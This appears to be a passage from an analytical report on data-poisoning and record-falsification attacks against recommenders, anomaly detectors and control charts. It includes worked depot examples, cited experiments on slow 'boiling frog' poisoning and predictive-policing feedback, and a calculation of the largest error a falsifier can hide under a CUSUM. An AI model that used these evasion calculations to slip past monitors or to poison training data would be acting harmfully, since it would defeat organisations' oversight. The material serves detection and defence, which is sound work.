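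Very small attacks are also hard to detect. *IndirectAD* (2025) includes tests with only five false users, or 0.05% of the total. On an older attack included for comparison, a detector had an AUC of 0.55, little better than chance.

Some newer recommenders are language models, or use one to read descriptions and reviews, so an item's description becomes another field that someone can falsify. Researchers have already studied attacks on these systems. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) cites a 2024 paper, *Stealthy attack on large language model based recommendation*. The detection rates of Li and colleagues do not apply to such systems, because their target was LightGCN, which learns from the links between users and items and reads no text.

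All this research assumes that the attacker invents whole users. That is easy on a shopping site, but an organisation usually ties its accounts to real employees, vehicles or workshops. An insider is more likely to add false entries to genuine histories. Suppose that when someone draws a certain filter, the invented depot's screen suggests the gasket most often issued for the same job. Of 200 filter jobs, 30 also used gasket X and 20 used gasket Y. A clerk who adds Y to 11 other filter jobs over a year puts Y ahead by 31 to 30. There is no false user to detect, and 11 false entries spread over a year do not form a burst that a timing detector could pick up.

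### Reversing a recommended repair

A model that recommends actions can be just as easy to mislead. Suppose the invented depot's workshop uses two repairs, A and B, for the same fault. Over a year, mechanics did each repair 500 times and recorded whether it worked. Repair A worked 400 times (80%) and repair B 370 times (74%), so a simple model recommends A.

A falsifier changes 16 of A's successes to failures and 16 of B's failures to successes.

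| | True successes | True rate | Recorded successes | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 400 of 500 | 80.0% | 384 of 500 | 76.8% |
| Repair B | 370 of 500 | 74.0% | 386 of 500 | 77.2% |
| Both | 770 of 1,000 | 77.0% | 770 of 1,000 | 77.0% |

The model now recommends B. The falsifier changed 32 of 1,000 records, or 3.2%, which is fewer than one a week. The overall success rate is still exactly 77%, so a manager who follows only that figure has no reason to be suspicious.

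If one repair truly has 30 more successes than another, changing 30 records erases its lead, and changing one more reverses it. When both repairs have the same number of cases, the share of records that a falsifier must change to reverse the lead is about half the difference between the success rates. That is about 3% of the records for a gap of 6 percentage points and about 0.5% for a gap of 1 point. But choosing the wrong repair does less harm when the gap is only 1 point.

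Chance variation makes the falsification harder to recognise. An 80% success rate measured over 500 cases typically varies by about 1.8 percentage points through chance alone (its standard error). Each repair's recorded rate moved by 3.2 points, less than two standard errors, so a mechanic who remembers A as the better repair might reasonably assume it had a poor year.

A model that recommended a repair only when that repair's lead exceeded two standard errors would offer some protection. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A's true lead is a little over twice that, but B's false lead is only 0.4 points, so the model would report a tie. To make it recommend B, the falsifier would have to change about 57 records, which is still only a little more than one a week.

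Models that give more specific advice can be easier to distort. Many decision-support systems give separate advice for each type of vehicle or range of mileage, which splits the records into small groups. If A succeeded in 40 of 50 cases in one group and B in 37 of 50, falsifying four outcomes is enough to put B ahead. An attacker targeting only one type of vehicle could falsify one outcome every three months.

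Deleting records can have the same effect. If somebody removes 38 of B's failures, B appears to have succeeded in 370 of 462 cases, or 80.1%, just ahead of A. Reinspecting the repaired vehicles would not expose the deletion, because every remaining record is true. Comparing the number of B jobs on record with the number of parts issued for them might reveal the gap.

Unlike the attack on the warfarin model, none of this requires optimisation. The falsifier only has to know which repair is ahead.

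### How recommendations shape the next records

A forecast affects later records indirectly, through the stock that a depot buys. A recommendation affects them more directly because it determines which action people take, and therefore which outcomes they can record.

Suppose the falsifier stops after the balanced falsification above, mechanics always follow the model, and the model retrains after every job. Every new job then uses repair B, which actually works 74% of the time, so the new, accurate records pull B's recorded rate down from 77.2%. After about 72 more jobs, or less than four weeks, B's rate drops below A's 76.8% on average, and the model recommends A again. The falsifier has to keep altering records for the model to keep recommending B.

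A falsifier who lowers only A's record has a much more lasting effect. If he changes 50 of A's successes to failures, about one a week, A's recorded rate falls to 70% while B's stays at its true 74%. The model then recommends B, and B's later results match its record. Nobody uses A any more, so there are no new results to correct A's record, and the model keeps wrongly recommending B even after the falsifier stops.

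The two methods also differ in how easy they are to notice. Lowering only A's record reduces the overall recorded success rate from 77% to 72%, a drop of nearly four standard errors, which a manager could notice by comparing it with earlier years. But once everyone switches to B, the recorded rate rises to 74%, so the manager sees an apparent improvement after adopting the model's advice, although the true rate has fallen from 77%.

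If mechanics keep using repair A, its recorded success rate slowly rises towards its true rate of 80%. If they choose A for one job in ten, its recorded rate becomes the higher of the two again after about 3,300 jobs, or more than three years' work. If they choose it for half the jobs, this takes about 670 jobs, or eight months. A workshop could therefore assign a fixed share of jobs to each repair at random, though it would sometimes use the repair that seems worse. This also protects against honest mistakes in the records.

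Similarly, a part ranked near the top of the screen gets more orders, which the model counts as evidence of demand. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people shifted their own ratings towards the predictions they saw, even when the researchers had manipulated those predictions. Genuine users can therefore reinforce a false rating without knowing it.

### Predictive policing

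The best-documented case of feedback from distorted records comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past police data to suggest where officers should patrol or whom they should watch. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes a simulation that applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a large American vendor, to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California.

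They first compared the police records with an independent estimate of drug use, which combined a national health survey with a model of the city's population. In the estimate, drug use was fairly evenly spread across Oakland. But recorded drug arrests were concentrated in two mostly non-white and low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other places.

The algorithm then used these records to choose areas for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at about the same rate.

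To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went. They added these crimes to the records and ran the algorithm again for the next day. Over the simulated year, the gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city grew. *To predict and serve?* describes such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

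The simulation shows how feedback could arise, but it doesn't measure what happened in any city. The Markup (2021) points out that the simulation used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The 20% is an assumption. PredPol has also said that it leaves drug offences out of its predictions. Some readers objected that the company uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports.

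*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems while under investigation or court-backed agreements over corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, the systems had access to data from the period of misconduct. The evidence was strongest in Chicago, where a list that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting relied heavily on arrest records.

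The fact that incorrect records were available to a model does not prove that they changed its predictions. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light only in 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence to confirm that the incorrect records entered the system.

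These cases involve different kinds of distortion. If police patrol one district more heavily and accurately record what they find, every record can be true while the records as a whole misrepresent the city. Correcting this requires an outside measure of crime, such as the survey Lum and Isaac used, rather than a check of individual records.

Deliberate manipulation leaves false or missing records. In a survey of more than a hundred retired New York police officers ranked captain or above, respondents said that pressure to reduce crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. According to Richardson and colleagues, some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, while officers planted drugs to meet arrest quotas. Like the storekeeper who hides a theft, these commanders and officers were not trying to poison a model.

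Someone attacking a predictive policing system would instead choose false records for their effect on the model. They might, for example, file false reports in one district to draw patrols away from another. Richardson and colleagues describe no such attack, but their cases show that people falsify operational records on a large scale for ordinary reasons, and that these records can remain available to models for years.

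They doubt that statistical methods can separate good police data from bad when the process that produced the data is suspect. They also quote P. Jeffrey Brantingham, who argues instead that researchers should try to detect and correct the biases rather than reject the data outright. Brantingham's approach seems more promising where an independent measure exists, as it did for drug use in Oakland. Without one, a model has little basis for distinguishing a district with more crime from a district with more police.

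Ordinary incentives could have the same effect in the invented workshop. If managers reward mechanics for successful repairs, those who prefer B may record doubtful results as successes. Thirty-one such entries in a year would be enough to reverse the recommendation, even if no mechanic knew the model existed.

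## Why can a slow change escape a detector that is regularly retrained?

An anomaly detector learns from past records what normal values look like and flags new records that lie too far from them. Operators retrain detectors, as they do forecasting models, because normal values change over time. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a study of one testbed in which such change made a detector trained on older data useless, and retraining on newer data solved the problem.

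A falsifier can also exploit retraining by entering a value a little higher than usual, which the detector accepts. At the next retraining, this value is part of the training data, so the range that counts as normal moves up slightly. The falsifier can then enter a value that would have caused an alarm before the retraining, and wait for the next retraining to move the range again.

Each false value only has to pass that week's version of the detector. Removing flagged records before retraining does not stop a slow change, because a patient falsifier avoids entering values the detector would flag.

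### A rolling baseline in the invented depot

Suppose the invented depot compares the number of units of the part issued each week with the mean of the previous 13 weeks, and flags any week that differs from the mean by more than 30 units (three standard deviations). The 13 weeks are a rolling baseline, a reference period that moves forward each week to include recent records. Recalculating the mean every week is the simplest form of retraining.

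The falsifier again adds 0.25 × *t* units in week *t*. The previous 13 weeks run from week *t* − 13 to week *t* − 1, and the middle one is week *t* − 7. Because the ramp is a straight line, the average addition over those weeks equals the addition in the middle week. Leaving random variation aside, the falsified value stands above the baseline by

0.25 × *t* − 0.25 × (*t* − 7) = 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 units

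| Week | Units added | Addition already in the baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 3.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 26 | 6.50 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| 39 | 9.75 | 8.00 | 1.75 |
| 52 | 13.00 | 11.25 | 1.75 |

The gap grows during the first quarter, while the baseline still contains clean weeks, and then stays at 1.75. Because the gap no longer depends on the week number, the detector responds the same way whether the ramp has reached 3 units or 300.

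The new record and the baseline both vary by chance, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 10.4 units. On a clean ledger, the detector would flag a week as too high about once in ten years. With the ramp, it would do so about once in six years, and the depot would have no reason to treat that alarm differently from any other. Recalculating the standard deviation along with the mean would not help either, because the ramp raises it only from 10 to about 10.05 within a 13-week window.

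For a baseline of *w* weeks, the gap is the weekly increase multiplied by (*w* + 1)/2. The gap would be only 0.6 units with a four-week baseline and 6.6 with a 52-week baseline. But a long baseline also lags behind real growth in demand, so it raises more false alarms when the depot's fleet expands.

The falsifier could go faster. If he added one more unit each week, he would reach 52 false units by the end of the year, and his records would be 7 units above the baseline. The detector would flag such a record about once in 75 weeks.

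Even a sudden change can come to look normal to a retrained detector if it raises no alarm at first. If someone inflates each week's figure by 13 units from the start, the gap is 13 units in the first week, and the chance of an alarm is about one in 20. The gap then shrinks by a unit a week as false records replace clean ones in the training data, and it is gone after 13 weeks. Measured against a frozen baseline of clean weeks, the gap would stay at 13 units, and the cumulative tests in the next section can add up smaller differences from that baseline.

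### The boiling frog in network traffic

Researchers call this kind of attack a boiling frog, after the story of a frog that stays in the pot because the water heats up slowly. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) describe an early experiment in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. The data covered 54 links, with 2,016 five-minute averages a week for each link.

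The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, such as many links becoming busy at the same time of day. It treated the four strongest patterns as normal and measured how much of each new reading they did not explain. It raised an alarm when the unexplained part was large.

The attacker in the experiment controls one site and plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a route with traffic. In the week before the attack, he sends useless traffic of varying volume along the same route. PCA fits its normal patterns to whatever varies most, so this traffic shifts them towards that route, and they leave less of the later flood unexplained.

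With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. When the useless traffic increased the average volume on the affected links by 4%, the miss rate doubled, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The boiling frog version spread the poisoning over several weeks. When the volume rose by 5% each week, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a follow-up from 2009, reports in general terms that slow poisoning needs much less added traffic and takes only moderately longer. For someone with lasting access to a stock ledger, the extra time is a minor drawback.

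The Abilene attack changes the amount of variation rather than the level. Something similar could happen in the invented depot if the detector's limit were three standard deviations, recalculated from recent records. A falsifier who raised the figures for some weeks by 10 units and lowered them for as many others by 10 would leave the mean at 100. But the standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 14, and the limit would widen from 30 units to about 42. A depot that retrains its detector should therefore record the limits as well as the baseline.

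Giving the detector more patterns did not protect it. Rubinstein and colleagues planned to test robust forms of PCA next, and the following year *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated three poisoning schemes and presented a defence for the same type of detector. Robust methods need most records to be untouched, which is plausible when an attacker controls one site out of 12, but not in the depot.

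### How far an attacker can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift a detector that tracks a moving average. The detector flags any record farther than a fixed distance, called the radius, from the average of its training data. In the depot, the radius is 30 units. The method also works for records with many measurements, where the average is a point in a space with many dimensions.

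The attacker knows how the detector works and has seen all its training data. He can add new records but cannot change or delete old ones. The detector rejects any record more than one radius from the current average, so each false record must lie within that distance.

Suppose the detector starts with *n* records and keeps everything it accepts. Each false record then has a smaller effect than the one before, because the average covers more and more data. After *i* false records, the average has moved by at most

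ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the number of false records an attacker needs grows exponentially with the shift. But a detector that never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to real change.

If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of *n* records, each false record can move the average by 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it. The shift after *i* false records can reach *i*/*n* radii, which grows without limit as *i* increases.

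| Shift of the average | False records needed if the detector keeps everything | False records needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1.7 × *n* | 1 × *n* |
| 2 radii | 6.4 × *n* | 2 × *n* |
| 3 radii | 19 × *n* | 3 × *n* |
| 5 radii | 147 × *n* | 5 × *n* |

The fixed-window formula applies exactly to exponential smoothing with a weight of 1/*n*, in which the new record replaces 1/*n* of the old average. The depot's forecast, with a weight of 0.2, therefore behaves like a detector with a window of five. Kloft and Laskov found that discarding the oldest record or a random one is no safer. They also simulated a detector that discards the old record most similar to the new one, and the attacker still made steady progress. A larger window only slows the attacker in proportion to its size.

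So far, every new record has been false. In many systems honest records arrive too, and they pull the average back. Suppose a share *ν* of the new records is false, and the average is already *D* radii too high. A false record raises it by 1/*n* of a radius, while an honest one lowers it by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when *ν* = (1 − *ν*) × *D*, which gives

*D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the records can therefore shift the average by at most about 0.05 radii, however long he continues. With 10% of the records he can shift it by up to 0.11 radii, and with half he can shift it by a full radius. The window size affects how quickly he approaches this limit, but not the limit itself.

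The limit depends on the strong assumption that honest records keep coming from one fixed distribution centred on the original average. This excludes concept drift, the main reason for using a moving window.

The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest record. As the average moves, some honest records on the far side fall outside the radius, and the detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds this limit, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the average can shift by at most about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepts every honest record.

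They tested these results on real requests to a web server and 20 types of attack. When the attacker controlled all the new data, he had to replace at most 35% of the 250 training requests for an attack to pass. When he controlled only part of the new data, he needed to control about 5% to 15% of it, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

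These percentages are low partly because the attacks were initially only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal range. In the invented depot, 13 units equal 0.43 radii, and a falsifier would need to supply about 30% of the records to hold the average that far from the truth.

The depot's ledger, however, has only one total per week for each part, and the clerk alters every one, so his share of the records is 100% and the limit no longer applies. Pooling records from several independent sources would restore the limit. If ten counters each reported a total, a clerk who controlled one of them could move the pooled average by at most 0.11 radii, or 3.3 units with the same radius.

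The limit on false alarms is also easier to apply to web traffic. A busy server receives enough requests in a day to estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a detector checking a weekly ledger would produce one false alarm in nearly four years.

### Experiments on a water treatment plant

Kravchik and colleagues studied neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The data set contains 51 sensor readings and device states, recorded every second during seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. The researchers chose seven attacks in which someone falsifies a water-level sensor's readings so that a tank overflows or runs too low, and simulated them on the normal data.

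The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained on normal data, so it reconstructed normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The residual was the largest difference between a recorded value and its reconstruction. The detector raised an alarm only if the residual stayed above a threshold for several readings in a row, so a brief spike did not set it off.

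The attacker could falsify one sensor's readings and wanted the detector to miss a specific later attack. To do this, the attacker fed in sequences of false readings, each of which had to avoid triggering an alarm. After each sequence, the researchers retrained the detector on that sequence and the most recent part of the older training data. The poisoning succeeded only if the retrained detector missed the planned attack and raised no false alarms on normal data.

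They tried two ways of choosing the false readings. The simple method moved step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack, and the optimised method used the detector's internal calculations to choose each step. The table shows the results for detectors that examined 2 to 30 consecutive readings at a time.

| Readings examined together | Simple method: successes out of 7 | False sequences needed | Optimised method: successes out of 7 | False sequences needed |
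|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1–11 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1–31 | 5 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 | 4–35 | 5 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 | 5–39 | 4 | 9–11 |

The simple method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the optimised method in 20. Optimisation therefore gave no great advantage on this plant, but even the simple method needed a copy of the detector to test each step on.

One attack lowers the reported water level by a millimetre every second until the tank overflows. With the default threshold of 0.2, on readings scaled to a range of 1, this attack was one of the easiest to hide. It needed only one or two false sequences, because such a gradual change starts with a small residual. All three failures of the simple method involved this attack, and they came after the researchers halved the threshold to 0.1.

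Lower thresholds also made poisoning harder in other tests, and below a certain level one of the attacks became impossible. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. The default threshold was therefore much higher than necessary, which probably made the detector look more vulnerable than a carefully tuned one would. But a plant with noisier sensors may need a higher threshold.

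When the detector examined longer sequences of readings, the attacker generally needed more false data. Ordinary detection was only slightly worse. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.846 for single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 for longer sequences.

### Paired detectors

Another defence runs two detectors, one that examines short sequences and one that examines long ones. Either can raise the alarm, so the attacker has to poison both at once. Kravchik and colleagues tested this on synthetic signals made of related sine waves, using the simple method. The table shows how many false sequences the attacker needed to hide changes of two sizes.

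| Detector | Change of 0.4 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examines 2 readings | 5 | 8 |
| Examines 22 readings | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The original training data were as long as ten of these sequences, so the attacker needed more than six times as much false data as clean data to hide the larger change from both detectors. The attack still succeeded. The experiment did not test paired detectors on the water plant.

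The invented depot could also compare the mean of the last 13 weeks with the mean of the last 52. At the end of the year, the slow ramp has raised the 13-week mean by 11.5 units and the 52-week mean by about 6.6. The difference of 4.9 units is about twice its standard deviation on a clean ledger. That is a much stronger signal than the 1.75 units in a single week's check, but real growth in demand would produce the same difference.

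### How realistic the attacks are

In the water plant experiments, the attacker has white-box knowledge, including the detector's learned parameters and its retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. The assumption is much less realistic for a technician who wants to hide a faulty pump.

They also conclude that the detectors have some inherent robustness, because the attacker often needed more false data than the whole original training set. Supplying that much data takes a long time, during which an operator may notice the poisoning or ordinary changes in the plant may undo it. This conclusion fits the synthetic signals best. On the water plant data, a few false sequences were enough to make a detector that examined two readings at a time miss most of the attacks.

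Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested attacks by someone who knows less about the detector. On synthetic signals, they tried false data designed for the autoencoder on a different kind of neural network. The poisoning failed in all 70 combinations of settings, although it reduced the second network's residuals by a similar amount. False data designed for short sequences usually worked against detectors that examined longer ones, but the reverse was rarely true. Keeping the type of detector secret may therefore help, though an insider could discover it.

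The study also used a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, in which automatic controllers respond to the sensor readings. False readings made the controllers change the real process, which could reveal the poisoning or shut the plant down too early, so the researchers had to train one model to predict the plant's reaction and another to predict a shutdown. They then poisoned the detector for all four of their planned attacks, using between 4 and 11 false sequences. In three cases the alarms disappeared. In the fourth they fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to be of much use.

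A stock ledger gives the falsifier less trouble of this kind, because surplus parts on a shelf do not trigger an automatic shutdown.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that corrupted training data have received much less direct study than attempts to evade a finished detector. It cites the 2021 and 2022 experiments as the work on detectors that keep updating, and mentions recent research on defences with mathematical guarantees.

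Other recent work compares new data with a fixed reference. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests three kinds of detector under gradual drift, all with a baseline from before the drift began. One detector raised many false alarms even without drift when it evaluated each step separately instead of requiring several unusual steps in a row. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), a cumulative test against a reference model detected aggressive poisoning but was less likely to detect stealthier versions.

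A fixed reference also has to be free of poisoned data when the organisation chooses it. If the invented depot set its baseline from the last 13 weeks of the ramp, the reference would be 111.5 units, and the first weeks of unpoisoned records afterwards would look too low.

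## Which statistical tests add up small changes, and what do they miss?

A control chart plots records in time order, with limits that mark the range of ordinary variation. In the simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, a record that crosses a limit raises an alarm, and any other record has no further effect.

Suppose the invented depot uses such a chart with a frozen baseline, taken from clean weeks before the slow ramp began. The baseline mean is 100 units and the standard deviation is 10, so an upper limit three standard deviations above the mean is 130 units. On a clean ledger, each week has a 0.135% chance of exceeding this limit, and the depot can expect about 0.07 crossings a year. The ramp raises the weekly chance to about 4.5% by week 52, and the expected number of crossings over the year to about 0.7. There is still nearly a 50% chance that no week crosses the limit, and a week that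 does will look like an isolated busy week.

Freezing the baseline has helped, because the recorded average ends the year 13 units above it, compared with 1.75 units above a rolling baseline. But the chart doesn't take into account that most of the recent weeks have been a little high.

### Adding up the differences

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the differences from the baseline. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces it to a 1954 paper by Page and gives this rule for detecting an increase:

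new total = old total + recorded issue − baseline mean − allowance, or 0 if the result is negative

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The allowance is a fixed amount that pulls the total back towards zero while nothing has changed. Without it, chance alone would carry the total further and further from zero. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a run of quiet weeks from offsetting a later increase.

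The best allowance is half the shift that the depot wants to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the method from a test, repeated after each record, of whether the data fit the old mean or a shifted mean better. For a shift from 100 to 105, a week above 102.5 fits the shifted mean better, so the allowance is 2.5 units, or 0.25 standard deviations. Bourazas cites a proof that, for a lasting shift of exactly the size the chart is set to detect, no other chart with the same false alarm rate has a shorter average delay.

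The table follows the slow ramp with this allowance and a threshold of 8.01 standard deviations, or 80.1 units. It leaves random variation aside.

| Week | Units added | Units added minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 13.75 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 30.00 |
| 30 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 52.50 |
| 34 | 8.50 | 6.00 | 75.00 |
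| 35 | 8.75 | 6.25 | 81.25 |

The alarm comes in week 35. The falsifier adds 8.75 units that week and has booked 157.5 false units in total. Random variation can move the alarm several weeks in either direction, but the chance of reaching the end of the year without one is at most about 1%.

The chart also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, which is the week after the total was last zero. On this path that is week 11, so an investigator who relied on the estimate would miss the first ten false entries.

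The same CUSUM fails against the 13-week rolling baseline. The gap of 1.75 units is 0.175 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance of 0.25, so the total never builds up. Even an abrupt change can go undetected. If the falsifier adds 13 units every week from the start, the CUSUM with a frozen baseline crosses its threshold of 80.1 units in week 8. With the rolling baseline, the gap shrinks by one unit a week, and the total peaks at only 60.5 units.

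### False alarms and detection delay

Two numbers describe the performance of such a test. One is the average number of records between false alarms. The other is the detection delay, the average number of records between a change and the alarm.

Bourazas gives an approximation for the interval between false alarms, with the allowance *k* and the threshold *h* both in standard deviations:

interval ≈ (e^*x* − *x* − 1) / (2 × *k*²), where *x* = 2 × *k* × (*h* + 1.166)

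For the depot's CUSUM, *x* is about 4.59 and the interval is about 742 weeks, or 14 years. The upper limit of three standard deviations gives one false alarm in 741 weeks, so the two tests are directly comparable. (A depot that also watches for decreases will have twice as many false alarms. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the usual figure of one in 370 records for a Shewhart chart with limits on both sides.)

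The next table shows the average delay if the falsifier adds the same amount every week.

| Units added each week | Test of each week | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 336 weeks | 84 weeks |
| 5 | 161 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 10 | 44 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 13 | 22 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 30 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

Smaller additions take longer to detect because each week contributes less evidence. With 10 false units a week, the CUSUM gains 7.5 units a week on average. With 5 it gains only 2.5, and with 2.5 it gains nothing on average, so the total crosses the threshold only by chance. Every test takes longer to detect smaller shifts, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of weeks. A shift half as large therefore takes about four times as many weeks to measure equally well.

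A higher threshold delays detection but causes far fewer false alarms. If the depot raised its threshold from 8.01 to 9.01 standard deviations, it would detect a 5-unit shift about four weeks later, and the interval between false alarms would grow from 742 to about 1,250 weeks.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) analyses real maintenance records from escalators whose repair times and fault-free periods were both getting shorter. Its CUSUM passed the alarm level by the 16th record, even with a threshold that would allow only one false alarm in about 3,000 records. A Shewhart chart raised no alarm, even at a setting that allowed one false alarm in 50. Nobody had falsified these records, but someone who slightly shortened the recorded times would produce the same pattern.

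### Weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average chart uses the same calculation as the depot's forecast and raises an alarm when the average moves too far from the frozen baseline.

With a weight of 0.2, the average has a standard deviation of 3.33 units on a clean ledger, so a limit of three standard deviations lies 10 units above the baseline. The slow ramp reaches it in week 44. With a weight of 0.05, the average varies less, the limit is 4.8 units, and the ramp reaches it in week 36. (The two settings have different false alarm rates, so this comparison is only approximate.)

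Weighted averages detect small changes better when the weight is small. In simulations reported in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025), a chart that combined weighted averages with a likelihood test took about 76 records to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation with a weight of 0.01, and 161 with a weight of 0.2. For a shift of two standard deviations, it took 6.3 records with the smaller weight and 3.9 with the larger. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) also found that a weight of 0.152 was better than 0.25 for a shift of half a standard deviation.

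A depot can run a Shewhart chart to catch large, sudden changes and a CUSUM alongside it to catch small, lasting ones. According to Bourazas, practitioners often do this. The combination raises more false alarms than either chart alone.

### Comparing whole distributions

Other tests compare all the values from one period with all the values from another. For every possible quantity, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of records at or below it in each period, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. With 52 weeks in each period, a difference above about 0.27 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

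Between a clean year and the year with the ramp, the underlying difference is about 0.25, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could easily miss the falsification. Comparing the yearly means works better, because they differ by 6.6 units, more than three times the standard error of about 2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is less sensitive to a change in the mean because it checks for every kind of change. It also ignores the order of the weeks, so a steady climb gives the same result as the same values in random order.

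Distribution tests are more useful for individual slips. Suppose mechanics at the invented depot fill in 1,300 slips a year for this part, 65 of them for exactly six units. If the falsifier books nearly all his false units as 57 slips of six, the number of such slips rises to 122. Chance alone would typically change it by only about 8. A chi-squared test, which compares the number of records in each category with the number expected, would clearly show the increase. It would miss a falsifier who copied the mix of quantities on genuine slips.

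### When the assumptions fail

All the depot calculations assume that the baseline mean is known exactly, but in practice the depot has to estimate it. An estimate from 13 clean weeks has a standard error of about 2.8 units, which is more than the allowance. If the estimate is 2.8 units too low, the average interval between false alarms falls from 742 weeks to about 72. If it is 2.8 units too high, the CUSUM detects the ramp in week 46 instead of week 35. A full year of clean data reduces the standard error to 1.4 units, but an estimate 1.4 units too low still produces a false alarm about every 190 weeks.

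The calculations also assume that the weeks are independent. Often they are not, because busy weeks in a workshop tend to follow one another. This autocorrelation causes more false alarms, since a run of high values is no longer strong evidence of a lasting change. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring records reduces the interval between false alarms from 200 records to 38.

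The usual remedy for autocorrelation is to predict each record from the one before and apply the CUSUM to the residuals. This also removes part of the evidence, because the previous record is false too. If consecutive weeks at the invented depot had a correlation of 0.5, the residuals would contain only about half of the false addition, and the CUSUM would cross its threshold in week 50.

Seasonal demand causes a similar problem. If the depot issues 110 units a week in the winter half of the year and 90 in the summer half, a CUSUM with a baseline of 100 will raise an alarm 11 weeks into every winter. The depot could use a separate baseline for each week of the calendar, but three clean years would provide only three values to average for each week, so each baseline would have a standard error of 5.8 units. Fitting a smooth seasonal curve to all 156 weeks would give a more reliable baseline.

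Many spare parts leave the shelf only a few times a month, so their weekly figures do not follow a normal distribution. CUSUM charts can handle such data. Bourazas gives versions for counts, and the international standard described in iTeh's *Control charts* covers both counts and measurements.

A CUSUM is harder to use on a large catalogue. If the invented depot ran its CUSUM on 5,000 parts, it would get about seven false alarms a week. To get only one a quarter across the whole catalogue, it would have to raise the threshold from 8.01 to about 16.8 standard deviations. The chart would then detect the ramp in week 47, by which time the falsifier would have booked 282 of his 344.5 false units.

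### How much an attacker can hide

An attacker who knows the allowance and the threshold can try to stay just below an alarm. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, calculated how large a constant error someone can maintain for *n* records:

largest hidden error = threshold/*n* + allowance

For the invented depot and a period of 52 weeks, this is 80.1/52 + 2.5, or about 4 units a week, so the falsifier could hide about 210 false units in the first year. After that, with the total at the threshold, he could add only 2.5 units a week. If the depot tested each week separately, he could record just under 130 every week, which would add about 30 false units a week, or 1,560 a year.

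The depot's clerk would struggle to use all 210 units because he can't control the real demand he adds to. If he added 4 units every week regardless of demand, he would set off an alarm after about 40 weeks on average. But if he could see the running total, he could add less after busy weeks.

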